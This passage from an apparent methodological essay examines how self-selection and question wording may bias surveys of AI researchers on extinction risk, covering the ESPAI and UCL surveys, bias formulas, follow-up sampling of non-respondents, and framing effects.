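observed odds = [p × a] / [(1 − p) × b] = true odds × k

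Dividing by k gives the correction:

true odds = observed odds / k

For the 47% figure, the observed odds are 47 to 53, or 0.89. At k = 2, the true odds are 0.44, or a share of 31%. The table repeats this calculation for other values of k, and for the finding that 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome. The second column gives the response rates that would produce each ratio for the 47% figure, given ESPAI's overall response rate.

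| k | Response rate with the view / without it | True share giving at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment | True share giving at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% / 22% | 64% | 73% |
| 1 (no selection) | 15% / 15% | 47% | 58% |
| 1.4 | 18% / 13% | 39% | 49% |
| 2 | 23% / 12% | 31% | 41% |
| 3 | 31% / 10% | 23% | 31% |

The finding that a sizeable minority of AI researchers see a serious danger holds up well. Even at k = 3, almost a quarter of them would give at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. The 58% majority who gave at least a 5% chance is much more fragile. It disappears at a k of about 1.4, which would take response rates of 17% in that group and 13% among everyone else. The widely quoted median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome would fall at the same point, because the median is at least 5% only if half the group or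 more answers 5% or higher.

The ratio can also be below 1, if sceptics are the likelier group to reply, and the survey then understates concern.

For any majority claim, the value of k that removes the majority is the percentage who agree divided by the percentage who don't. Readers can calculate it even when the organisers haven't published a response rate. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents doubted that current approaches would scale to AGI. That majority would disappear only if doubters were about 3.2 times as likely to take part as everyone else. A similar calculation works for small minorities. In the University College London survey, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. For the true share to be 10%, those researchers would have to be less than a third as likely to respond as everyone else.

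### What a small correlation does to a large sample

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula in 2018 that describes the same problem using a correlation. Let f be the fraction of invited people who answered and σ the standard deviation of the opinion among everyone invited. Let ρ be the correlation between holding the opinion and answering, with answering coded as 1 and not answering as 0. Then:

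error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

A random sample of n people has a typical error of about σ / √n. Setting the two errors equal gives the size of the random sample that would be just as accurate:

effective sample size ≈ [f / (1 − f)] × (1 / ρ²)

With f at 15% and ρ at 0.05, this comes to 0.177 × 400, or about 71. ESPAI's 2,778 replies would then be worth about 71 replies from a random sample.

A correlation of only 0.05 would shift the 47% figure by about six percentage points. That correlation corresponds to a response rate of about 17% among people with the view and 14% among the rest, or a k of about 1.3. The usual margin of error for that question, which treats its 1,321 respondents as a random sample, is less than three points. At k = 2, the correlation is about 0.15, and the replies are about as informative as eight random ones.

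The formula includes the fraction of people who replied but not the number of replies. If ESPAI had invited ten times as many researchers and got the same response rate and correlation, the bias would have been the same size. But the survey's margin of error would have been smaller, so the result would have looked more reliable.

AI Impacts describes the London survey as 53% larger than ESPAI. It puts the London response rate at 4%, after noticing that the London team apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. If the correlation were again 0.05, the roughly 4,250 remaining replies would carry less information than 20 randomly sampled ones. Nobody knows the correlation in either survey, and it could differ between them because their invitations and topics differed.

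### Who stayed away

Critics of ESPAI suspect selection was strong. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes three researchers invited to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined, complaining that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't reply, and said she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

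Only Dietterich's decision is a clear case of the bias critics fear, in which a sceptic's answers are missing because of their opinions. Van Erven's answers are in the data. Mitchell's stated reason was unrelated to extinction, though she thought the survey would over-represent junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard".

Critics also object that some of the survey's funding came from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on the dangers of AI. Sympathetic researchers might have recognised the organisers and been more willing to take part. Other critics say the results don't match what they hear from colleagues in computer science, but those colleagues aren't a random sample either.

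Grace answers several of these points in the AI Impacts FAQ. In 2022 the team varied the logos on its invitations, and response rates were similar across the combinations, although this wasn't a careful experiment. In 2023 it added four venues whose authors were less likely to have seen an earlier survey, and those authors gave similar answers on extinction. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. She treats that figure as a rough upper limit on safety researchers' share of the respondents.

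Grace also accepts that some people refused because of their opinions. In 2024 the team gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Grace suggests such motives might account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks that unlikely.

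These figures allow a rough pessimistic estimate. If the 10.3% were all worried enough to give high probabilities, removing them from the results lowers the 47% figure to 41% and the 58% figure to 53%. If we then assume that 10% of the non-respondents stayed away because they thought the danger negligible, and that the other 90% resembled the remaining respondents, the bias formula lowers the 41% to about 37% and the 53% to 48%. The two steps together are equivalent to a k of about 1.5.

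This is too harsh in some ways, because worried researchers belong to the profession and should count for something. But it leaves out a milder, possibly more common kind of selection. People who find the subject dull might be slightly less likely both to answer and to worry, without feeling strongly enough to refuse on principle.

Self-selection could also have occurred among the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. They could look at up to three pages of questions, and the third mentioned human extinction. AI Impacts argues that they were too few to cause much bias, which is fair for most of the results. But if all 492 had stayed and given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the 58% majority would have fallen to 49%. Many of them probably left for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time.

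A ratio of 1.5 isn't outlandish, since the comparison with non-respondents implies that researchers outside industry were at least 1.5 times as likely to answer as those in it. But employment obviously affects whether people answer surveys, because it affects how busy they are and how much they care about $50. An opinion about extinction is less directly connected with answering, especially when the invitation doesn't mention extinction. I therefore expect k to be nearer 1 than 2, which is enough to support the claim about a sizeable minority but not the claim about a majority.

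### Respondents who had thought little about the risk

Grace also looked separately at respondents who were unlikely to have taken part because of AI risk. They had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines (the questionnaire's example was that the subject had come up in conversation a few times). According to AI Impacts, their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. Removing everyone with a strong interest in the subject would therefore leave the headline figure unchanged.

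This is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about people who didn't respond, because those who had thought little about the subject also chose whether to answer, and the less worried among them may have answered less often. The median can also miss changes when people favour round numbers, since it can stay at exactly 5% while the share of people giving 5% or more changes considerably.

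A table in Grace and colleagues' appendix seems to undermine the reply. In it, 71% of the people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. If those figures were right, the overall result would depend heavily on how many people from each group answered.

But the table conflicts with other results in the same paper. The next table gives both groups a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The figures for extremely good outcomes also conflict. Only 41% of those who had thought more supposedly answered above 10%, yet their median was 15%.

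The first table appears to contain an error, because its figures don't fit the survey's overall total. Its percentages and group sizes imply that about 1,000 people in the two groups gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Only about 1,030 people in the whole survey gave it a 10% chance or more, so almost none of the roughly 970 respondents outside the two groups could have done so. The team has published its anonymised data, so anyone can recalculate the table. Until someone does, the 71% is not reliable enough to quote.

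The paper's medians for the extinction questions are a safer guide than the faulty table. They were 9% among people who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less, so over-representing the first group would raise the results, but by much less than the table suggests.

### Reporting the result

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in June 2026 its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon". The 2023 figures are therefore the most recent published in the series.

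Organisers of any new survey should publish the number of working addresses and how many people opened, started and finished the questionnaire. Next to each headline percentage, they should give the value of k at which the claim would fail. They can also include a margin of error, with a note that it covers only chance variation and not the effect of who chose to answer.

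## Drawing a random sample and following up non-respondents

Readers of a finished survey can only guess at k, but organisers planning a new one can estimate it by drawing a small random sample and spending most of their money on following up people who don't reply. The two largest surveys of AI researchers used mass emails instead, to about 20,000 people in one case and 100,000 in the other.

### What random selection guarantees

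In a probability sample, organisers use a chance procedure to pick people from the sampling frame, and everyone on the frame has a known chance of selection greater than zero. Opinions play no part in the draw. The people picked therefore resemble the whole frame, on average, in every respect, including ones the organisers never thought to measure. For a yes-or-no opinion, the usual margin of error is:

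margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of people who hold the opinion and n is the number drawn. With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is about three percentage points. The length of the list hardly matters, so 1,000 names represent a list of 165,000 about as well as a list of 20,000.

This guarantee applies to the people drawn but not to those who reply, because nobody knows how likely each person was to reply. If 900 of the 1,000 don't reply, the other 100 are in effect an opt-in sample. *Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025) reports that some pollsters have concluded that random sampling is obsolete, and that they should start with cheaper volunteers and spend the savings on statistical corrections.

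Organisers who draw a random sample know who hasn't answered and can follow up with them, which they can't do with an open link because they don't know who saw it.

### The London survey

For the University College London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, in four categories covering AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. The papers had 165,226 authors. The team picked 99,516 of them at random and sent each an invitation and two reminders in June and July 2024, but offered no payment.

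| Who counts as a respondent | Number | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started the questionnaire | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Everyone who completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Everyone whose answers the team analysed | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, citing a standard definition that counts partly completed questionnaires. But its findings come from the 4,260 questionnaires it kept, so 4.3% is the better figure for judging them. The team kept only completed questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, which presumably explains why another 1,058 completed ones are missing.

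O'Donovan and colleagues call their method a "purposive, convenience sampling approach", meaning that they chose a suitable group and sampled people they could easily reach. They picked arXiv because researchers outside universities use it too. AI Impacts complains that the choice of population isn't transparent. O'Donovan and colleagues also say that some self-selection is likely, since people interested in such questions probably don't represent the field perfectly. Their label fairly describes who ended up in the data, but it understates the use of random sampling.

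UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) describes its survey as the largest of AI researchers to date. The survey's main weakness was its size, because the team invited 60% of the authors it had found, far more than a random sample requires. About 5,000 invitations, a twentieth as many, would have been plenty if most people had replied, and the team could have put the effort it saved into persuading people to reply.

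### Surveys checked against the truth

In 2008, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva pooled earlier studies and found that the response rate was a poor predictor of the average size of non-response bias. Jabkowski and colleagues point out that a 2018 review of 69 papers did find more bias where response rates were lower.

Their own study covers 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020, all with random samples. Response rates fell over the period, but bias did not increase. They measured bias by the sex of respondents, using information on marital status and household size. Among married couples living alone, for example, a survey should reach about as many wives as husbands. The result is reassuring about the balance of men and women, but it does not show whether respondents' opinions were representative.

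Pew tested survey accuracy on a wider range of facts. In 2021 it put the same questions to six online samples of about 5,000 US adults each. Three were probability panels, which recruit members by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. The other three were opt-in samples recruited through sources such as advertisements and reward websites. *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023) checked the results against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples.

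The panels did this with response rates of only 1.4%, 3% and 7%, counting people who had refused to join or later left as non-respondents.

Much of the opt-in error seems to have come from people who clicked "yes" to almost everything, probably to finish quickly. A survey emailed to named researchers should attract fewer of them, so the advantage of random sampling may be smaller there than in Pew's test.

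All three panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, while two of the opt-in samples came within one point. The opt-in samples were also closer on COVID-19 vaccination. Mercer and Lau attribute the turnout error to the panels having too many politically and civically engaged people. People who feel a duty to vote probably also feel some duty to answer surveys.

Much larger surveys had larger errors on vaccination. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with official counts of adults who had received a first dose. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and a Census Bureau survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. By late May 2021 the Facebook survey put uptake at 70% when the official figure was 53%, according to Harvard University's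 *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The Census Bureau survey's estimate was 14 points too high.

Both surveys invited people at random, but Facebook could draw only from its active users, and the Census Bureau only from the 81% of households for which it had a phone number or email address. Most of the people invited didn't answer. By Meng's formula, the Facebook survey's weekly estimates in April were only as accurate as those from a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

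The third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 respondents per round, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a nearly complete list of addresses and gave internet access to members who had none. Small surveys aren't automatically better, though. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two missed the official figure.

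In these comparisons, bias depended less on the response rate than on whether what the survey measured was related to who took part. Accurate results on other topics therefore don't rule out bias in a survey about AI risk.

### Asking scientists one question

Organisers can also make the survey so short that refusing takes almost as long as answering. For *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024), Vickers, Adamo and colleagues emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked them to rate their agreement with one statement, that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Nearly all the emails came from an academic at the scientist's own institution. With a single reminder and no mention of payment, 6,807 (33.9%) replied. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global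 scientific consensus* (2024) reports that 93.2% agreed.

That is about eight times the London rate, though the surveys differed in too many ways to attribute the difference to any one feature. The majority is also very secure. By the calculation in the previous section, it would disappear only if scientists who agreed were almost 14 times as likely to reply as the others.

Vickers and colleagues deliberately chose an uncontroversial statement while testing the method, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on a divisive subject. The institutions weren't a random sample, since most of the coordinators were philosophers of science who already knew one another. The team also left out scientists in industry, partly because few have public email addresses, but a survey of AI researchers could hardly leave them out.

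Organisers could send a one-question version to people who have ignored a longer questionnaire, though one question can't cover a subject as complicated as AI risk. Everyone would need to get the question in the same words.

### Following up a sample of the silent

In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, published a way to deal with non-response without pursuing everybody. The organisers make a cheap first attempt to reach the whole sample, then an expensive second attempt to reach a random part of those who didn't answer. For AI researchers, it could work like this:

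1. Draw about 1,000 names at random from the frame, and check each person's contact details by hand.
2. Send a short advance notice, then a personal invitation with a substantial payment.
3. Send several reminders, and end this phase on a date set beforehand.
4. Draw a random subsample of the people who haven't answered. Offer them much more money, telephone them, ask a colleague to write, and let them answer only the main question if they prefer.
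5. Combine the two groups, letting the follow-up group stand for everyone who was silent at the end of step 3.

Suppose n people are drawn, n₁ answer in the first phase and n₂ do not. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is:

estimate = (n₁ / n) × first-phase average + (n₂ / n) × follow-up average

If the London team had followed up a random sample of the people missing from its analysis, the 4,260 analysed answers would have received only about 4% of the weight, and the follow-up group, however small, would have received the rest.

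Organisers must choose the follow-up group at random, not by who seems easiest to persuade. *Science and survey management* discusses a final phase of the US National Survey of Family Growth that favoured areas with many unfinished cases and people who looked more likely to respond. This approach tends to produce more interviews at a lower cost each, but without a correction for the unequal chances of selection, it would underrepresent the people least like those who had already answered.

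*Invitation appeals and STEM academic scientists research participation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which cash paid in advance worked better than other rewards, and advance notices raised response rates among scientists by about three percentage points. Reminders also help, though each one adds less than the last. According to AI Impacts, the 2022 ESPAI's response rate rose from 8% or 9% to about 17% after several reminders.

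Paying respondents doesn't always work, because some public institutions don't let their staff accept money and a small sum can seem insulting. Chen and colleagues found in their own experiments that detailed invitations worked better when the topic was polarised and highly relevant to the recipients. A vaguer invitation to a survey on AI risk may therefore attract fewer people, but it is less likely to attract them because of their opinions.

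Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 non-respondents, but only three answered. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to estimate the remaining bias in ESPAI. These payments would fit best in a follow-up, where a few large ones would yield more information than the same money spread over thousands of people.

### The same budget spent two ways

Suppose 40% of the researchers on a list hold some view, and they are 1.5 times as likely to answer a survey as the others. The organisers have $100,000 for payments and follow-up, about enough to pay 2,000 people $50 each.

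In a mass mailing to 20,000 researchers, 8,000 would hold the view and 12,000 would not. If 1,000 people from each group reply, the response rate is 10% and the survey reports that 50% hold the view.

The alternative is to draw 1,000 people and offer them $100 each. About 400 of them hold the view. Suppose 300 reply, 150 from each side, so the first phase also gives 50%. Of the 700 who don't reply, 250 hold the view. The organisers pick 140 of the 700 at random and spend $500 on each, $300 in payment and $200 in staff time. If all 140 answer, about 50 will hold the view, or 36%. The estimator gives 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 36%, which is 40%.

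| | Mass mailing | Two-phase survey |
|---|---|---|
| People drawn | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Replies | 2,000 | 300, then 140 |
| Cost | 2,000 × $50 = $100,000 | 300 × $100 + 140 × $500 = $100,000 |
| Estimate (true figure 40%) | 50% | 40% |
| Usual margin of error | ±2 points | ±6 points |

The mass mailing has the smaller margin of error, but its range of 48% to 52% excludes the true figure. The two-phase range is 34% to 46%. Simply pooling the 440 replies from the two phases would give 45%, because the pool contains too many early respondents.

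The follow-up also lets us calculate k. It implies that 400 of the 1,000 people hold the view. Of those, 150 answered the first phase, a rate of 37.5%. The rate among the other 600 was 25%, so k is 37.5 / 25 = 1.5.

Some people will refuse even $300. Suppose only 84 of the 140 (60%) answer. If those who hold the view are still 1.5 times as likely to reply, the combined estimate is about 47%, not much better than the mass mailing. If the extra money and attention reduce the ratio to 1.2, the estimate is 43%. A follow-up that still leaves many non-respondents is therefore poor value for money.

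Even so, the range of possible answers narrows a great deal. The 84 people represent 60% of the silent group, so the two phases together account for 72% of the original sample. With a ratio of 1.2 in the follow-up, the share holding the view would be 32% if none of the remaining 28% hold it and 60% if all of them do, before sampling error. The same calculation for the mass mailing gives 5% and 95%.

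A mass mailing is still the better choice if selection is very weak. In this example, with a complete follow-up, it would be more accurate only if k were below about 1.1. It also produces enough replies to compare subgroups, while a sample of 440 is often too small for this. Organisers who want both accuracy and subgroup comparisons could send the mass mailing and set aside part of the budget to follow up 150 or so non-respondents.

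### Weighting by known traits

Most organisers rely on weighting instead, because it costs almost nothing. They compare the respondents with the full list and give more weight to under-represented groups. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues got answers from 524 of the 3,030 researchers they contacted. They found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia and had lower h-indexes (a measure of publications and citations).

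Suppose academics make up 60% of a list but 80% of the respondents, and everyone else works in industry. Each academic's answer gets a weight of 60/80, or 0.75, and each industry researcher's answer gets a weight of 40/20, or 2. If 50% of the academics and 30% of the industry researchers who replied are worried about AI, weighting lowers the overall figure from 46% to 42%.

This removes the bias only if, within each group, the people who answered hold the same views as those who didn't. In the mass mailing example, suppose that 40% of academics and 40% of industry researchers hold the view. If people who hold it are 1.5 times as likely to reply in both groups, 50% of respondents in each group will hold it, so any weighted average of the two groups will also be 50% rather than the true 40%.

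The Census Bureau weighted its vaccine survey by education, race, age and sex, and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, the main traits used to weight the Facebook survey. The reweighted estimate was two points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey at that time. Most of the difference therefore came from who was in each sample, not from the weights. Pew's panels overestimated turnout even though Pew had weighted them by voter registration and volunteering, which are closely related to voting.

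Pollsters can remove the error completely if they know the true figure. Since June 2021, the polling organisation AP–NORC has weighted its COVID-19 surveys to match the official vaccination figures. Surveys that ask AI researchers whether they expect a catastrophe can't be corrected this way, because there is no official count of those who do.

Survey organisers can record public signs of opinion, such as papers on AI safety or signatures on open letters, for everyone they invited. If signatories of the 2023 extinction statement replied at twice the rate of other researchers, that would be good evidence of selection by opinion, and weights could correct for that part of the selection. But most researchers have left no such sign, so organisers can learn their views only by getting them to answer.

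## Telling selection apart from question wording

Two surveys can produce different results even if everyone invited to both answers, because their questions may differ. A framing effect is a change in the same people's answers caused by how a question is asked. Readers who see only the headline figures can easily mistake this for a selection effect.

### ESPAI's 5% and London's 3%

In the London survey, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. This does not contradict ESPAI's median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, which is a probability rather than a share of researchers.

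We can't infer much about the London survey's figure from ESPAI's, or the reverse. If every AI researcher thought extinction had a 5% chance but worried most about misinformation, which is already happening, ESPAI would report a median of 5% and the London survey would report 0%. If instead 3% of researchers were certain of extinction and everyone else thought it impossible, ESPAI's median would be 0% and the London survey would report 3%.

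The London team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and got 3,718 written answers. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted them by hand into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three. Existential risk got 3.4%. Related worries had their own categories: alignment and control (whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control) with 4.0%, advanced AI with 2.0%, unspecified safety fears with 1.6% and human disempowerment with 1.0%. These five categories add up to 12%, or less if some answers fell into several of them. ESPAI's direct question combined some of these worries, since it included permanent disempowerment. The narrow existential risk category therefore explains part of the low London figure, but most of the contrast with ESPAI comes from asking for a single worry.

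Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts some of this in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Karanam writes that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about control or alignment. But the article's full title ends "Our survey suggests not", which is too strong, because a question about people's greatest worry doesn't measure how many are also concerned about something else.

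ESPAI's own data suggest that its respondents might have answered the London question much the same way. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them, chosen at random, how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Misinformation ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. Across the whole survey, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the 1,345 were typical, at least 44% of them (86 + 58 − 100) must have held both views.

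O'Donovan's team complains that ESPAI's approach leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. ESPAI partly addresses this by including eleven scenarios and a space for adding another. The complaint is fairer when applied to the extinction questions, which collect a number even from people who would never have raised the subject. The London question has the opposite weakness, because it records nothing about extinction from anyone who worries more about something else.

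The London survey also shows a framing effect. When researchers could tick several possible harms on a list, the top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In their written answers, malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs came first, while privacy got 4.0% and training data 1.1%. The same people produced both rankings, so selection can't explain the difference.

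### One sample, several dates

The largest framing effects in ESPAI concern timing. The organisers randomly split respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) into two groups. One group estimated the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

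ESPAI's headline date of 2047 combines the two groups. With only one format, it would have been about 2040 or 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, though that shift is still informative because both surveys used both formats. The gap is also larger than the biggest regional difference Grace and colleagues report, which is that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Surveying only graduates of Asian universities instead of only everyone else would therefore change the date less than switching from one format to the other.

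The gap was even wider when the organisers asked about jobs. HLMI requires machines to outdo human workers at every task, and "full automation of labour" requires the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so full automation should arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier. Respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2116, 69 years later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions got such different answers. People may not think of occupations as collections of tasks. Also, only the HLMI version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations version, people had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon's whole working day could easily make full automation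 seem further off. Both 2040 and 2116 come from ESPAI, but a reader who saw those dates in two separate surveys would probably suspect that the organisers had asked different kinds of experts.

Other changes in wording did little. The organisers asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half the respondents an extra example about reducing bias. It made no detectable difference. The three versions of the extinction question also produced fairly similar answers:

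| What the question asked about | Gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 51% | 10% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 41% | 5% |

The second row describes one way the first could happen, so it should be less likely, yet its median is twice as high. Much of that gap arises because respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can double when a few more answers push a share past one half. The share answering 10% or more was 47% for the first row and 51% for the second, a difference that chance alone could produce in groups of this size.

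Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence about which timing format works better. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, they had 1,147 people predict quantities such as the dollar's value in Russian roubles. Participants sometimes supplied quantities for fixed probabilities and sometimes supplied probabilities for fixed ranges. Their accuracy in the first and last rounds correlated at 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges. Fixed probabilities are therefore better for finding out who forecasts well, although some people misunderstood the format and gave numbers that fell when they should have risen. The experiment doesn't show that fixed probabilities bring a group's average closer to the truth, least of all for events decades away, so it is no reason to prefer 2040 to 2057.

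### Whether 5% means 5%

A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives. People who give that estimate and still name misinformation as the greater worry may worry more about likely or immediate harms than about enormous ones. They may also not mean 5% literally.

The best evidence for the second explanation comes from a survey that accompanied a 2022 forecasting tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated risks to humanity. The researchers also surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Williams. The graduates' median estimate was a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

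The researchers then gave the same group ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They asked for the risk again in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

Ezra Karger discussed the result in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024). When the team removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest remaining number. Karger thinks they may have been bad at estimating small probabilities, or may have meant only that the risk was very low. He also recalls Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, describing herself as an optimist about AI and putting the chance of extinction at about 15%.

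Katja Grace gives several reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ for doubting that the effect carries over to AI researchers. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, and it is hard to believe they all meant tiny numbers. Grace knows of only one observation of the effect, and adds that the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable. If examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should also give lower numbers, since they would have come across such examples, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones.

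The argument from whole numbers is weak because it applies equally to the graduates. Their 5% for extinction from any cause wasn't a rounded-up zero either, and they still abandoned it. The argument from reflection also has a problem because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge in their paper, worried people may think about the subject more. Grace's argument about reliability is stronger. If people pick the lowest number available, "1 in 30 million" may reflect the list of examples more than any belief about AI.

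Researchers' mathematical training may protect them somewhat. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, expected a smaller effect among its experts because most already had views on the subject. The employee was commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Another commenter replied that an effect a hundred times smaller would still matter a great deal. Most ESPAI respondents had also thought less about the subject than the tournament's experts presumably had. At the time of the interview, Karger's team hadn't tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters.

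Organisers could repeat the experiment on AI researchers fairly cheaply. The original changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so a new one should vary them separately. Some researchers would see rare events and answer in percentages, while others would see only common events, such as the roll of a die, and answer "1 in X". Until someone does this, ESPAI's 5% is good evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the danger, but weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

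### Separating the two effects

To find out why two surveys disagree, organisers need to put both wordings to both samples, deciding at random which wording each person gets. Suppose 50% of conference authors agree with one question about AI risk, and 20% of a professional society's members agree with another. The organisers rerun both surveys with both questions and get these invented results:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
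|---|---|---|
| Conference authors | 50% | 28% |
| Society members | 42% | 20% |

Changing the question moves the result by 22 points in either sample, and changing the sample moves it by 8 points with either question. Wording therefore accounts for 22 points of the original 30-point gap, and selection accounts for at most 8.

Selection and wording can't always be separated this neatly, because the selection effect may differ between wordings. If only 30% of the society's members had agreed with question 1, the samples would differ by 20 points on that question and 8 on the other. There would be no single selection effect, so the organisers should report both figures. This could easily happen with extinction estimates, if examples of rare events lower one group's numbers more than another's.

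The remainder can include effects other than selection. ESPAI and the London survey ran more than half a year apart, and opinions may have changed in between. Organisers should survey both samples at the same time and put the same questions before the ones being compared, since earlier questions can affect answers too. Even then, the remainder combines differences between the two lists of people with differences in who replied, and only a follow-up of non-respondents can separate them.

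For ESPAI and the London survey, the organisers would ask a random half of each sample the open question about worries and the other half the extinction question. The open question should come before anything that mentions a particular danger. The same people should sort all the written answers without knowing which survey each came from. About 400 replies to each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, but the same chance of detecting a five-point difference would require about 1,600 replies to each.

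Nobody has run this full test on the two surveys, but some existing results hold the wording constant. Authors from the four venues that ESPAI added in 2023 gave a date for HLMI within about three months of the date given by authors from the other two. This suggests that the choice of venue mattered little, but the comparison can't detect a bias that affected replies from all six. In the 2022 tournament, the median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Both groups answered the same question, so the eightfold gap must be at least partly due to who was in each group.

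Comparing those AI experts' 3% with ESPAI's 5% is much less informative. The tournament asked only about extinction, while ESPAI also included permanent disempowerment, and that could account for the whole difference. The gap between ESPAI and the 2019 survey of machine-learning authors, which had a median of 2%, is more likely to reflect a selection effect, because both surveys described the extremely bad outcome in the same words.

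Readers who have only the published figures can compare the gap between two surveys' results with the framing effects measured within one of them. If two surveys of AI researchers used different question formats and their HLMI forecasts differ by 15 years, wording alone could explain the difference.

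## Choosing experts by peer nomination or ranking

ESPAI and the London survey both started from lists of published authors. Organisers of smaller panels often ask experts to name other experts instead, or they rank candidates by how highly their peers regard them. This helps them find people missing from author lists, such as company engineers who don't publish, but it also gives the nominators control over who is on the panel.

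### Nominations, citations and votes

Snowball sampling starts with a few recruits, who suggest more people, who may then suggest others. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recruited partly in this way. The researchers invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven came from a literature search, eight from conference workshops, and ten from participants' suggestions or contacts made through MATS, a training programme in AI alignment research. The researchers asked participants to suggest people who might "disagree with [them]", but participants could only suggest critics they had heard of. *Prioritization of Risks* also used snowballing, as one of four recruitment channels.

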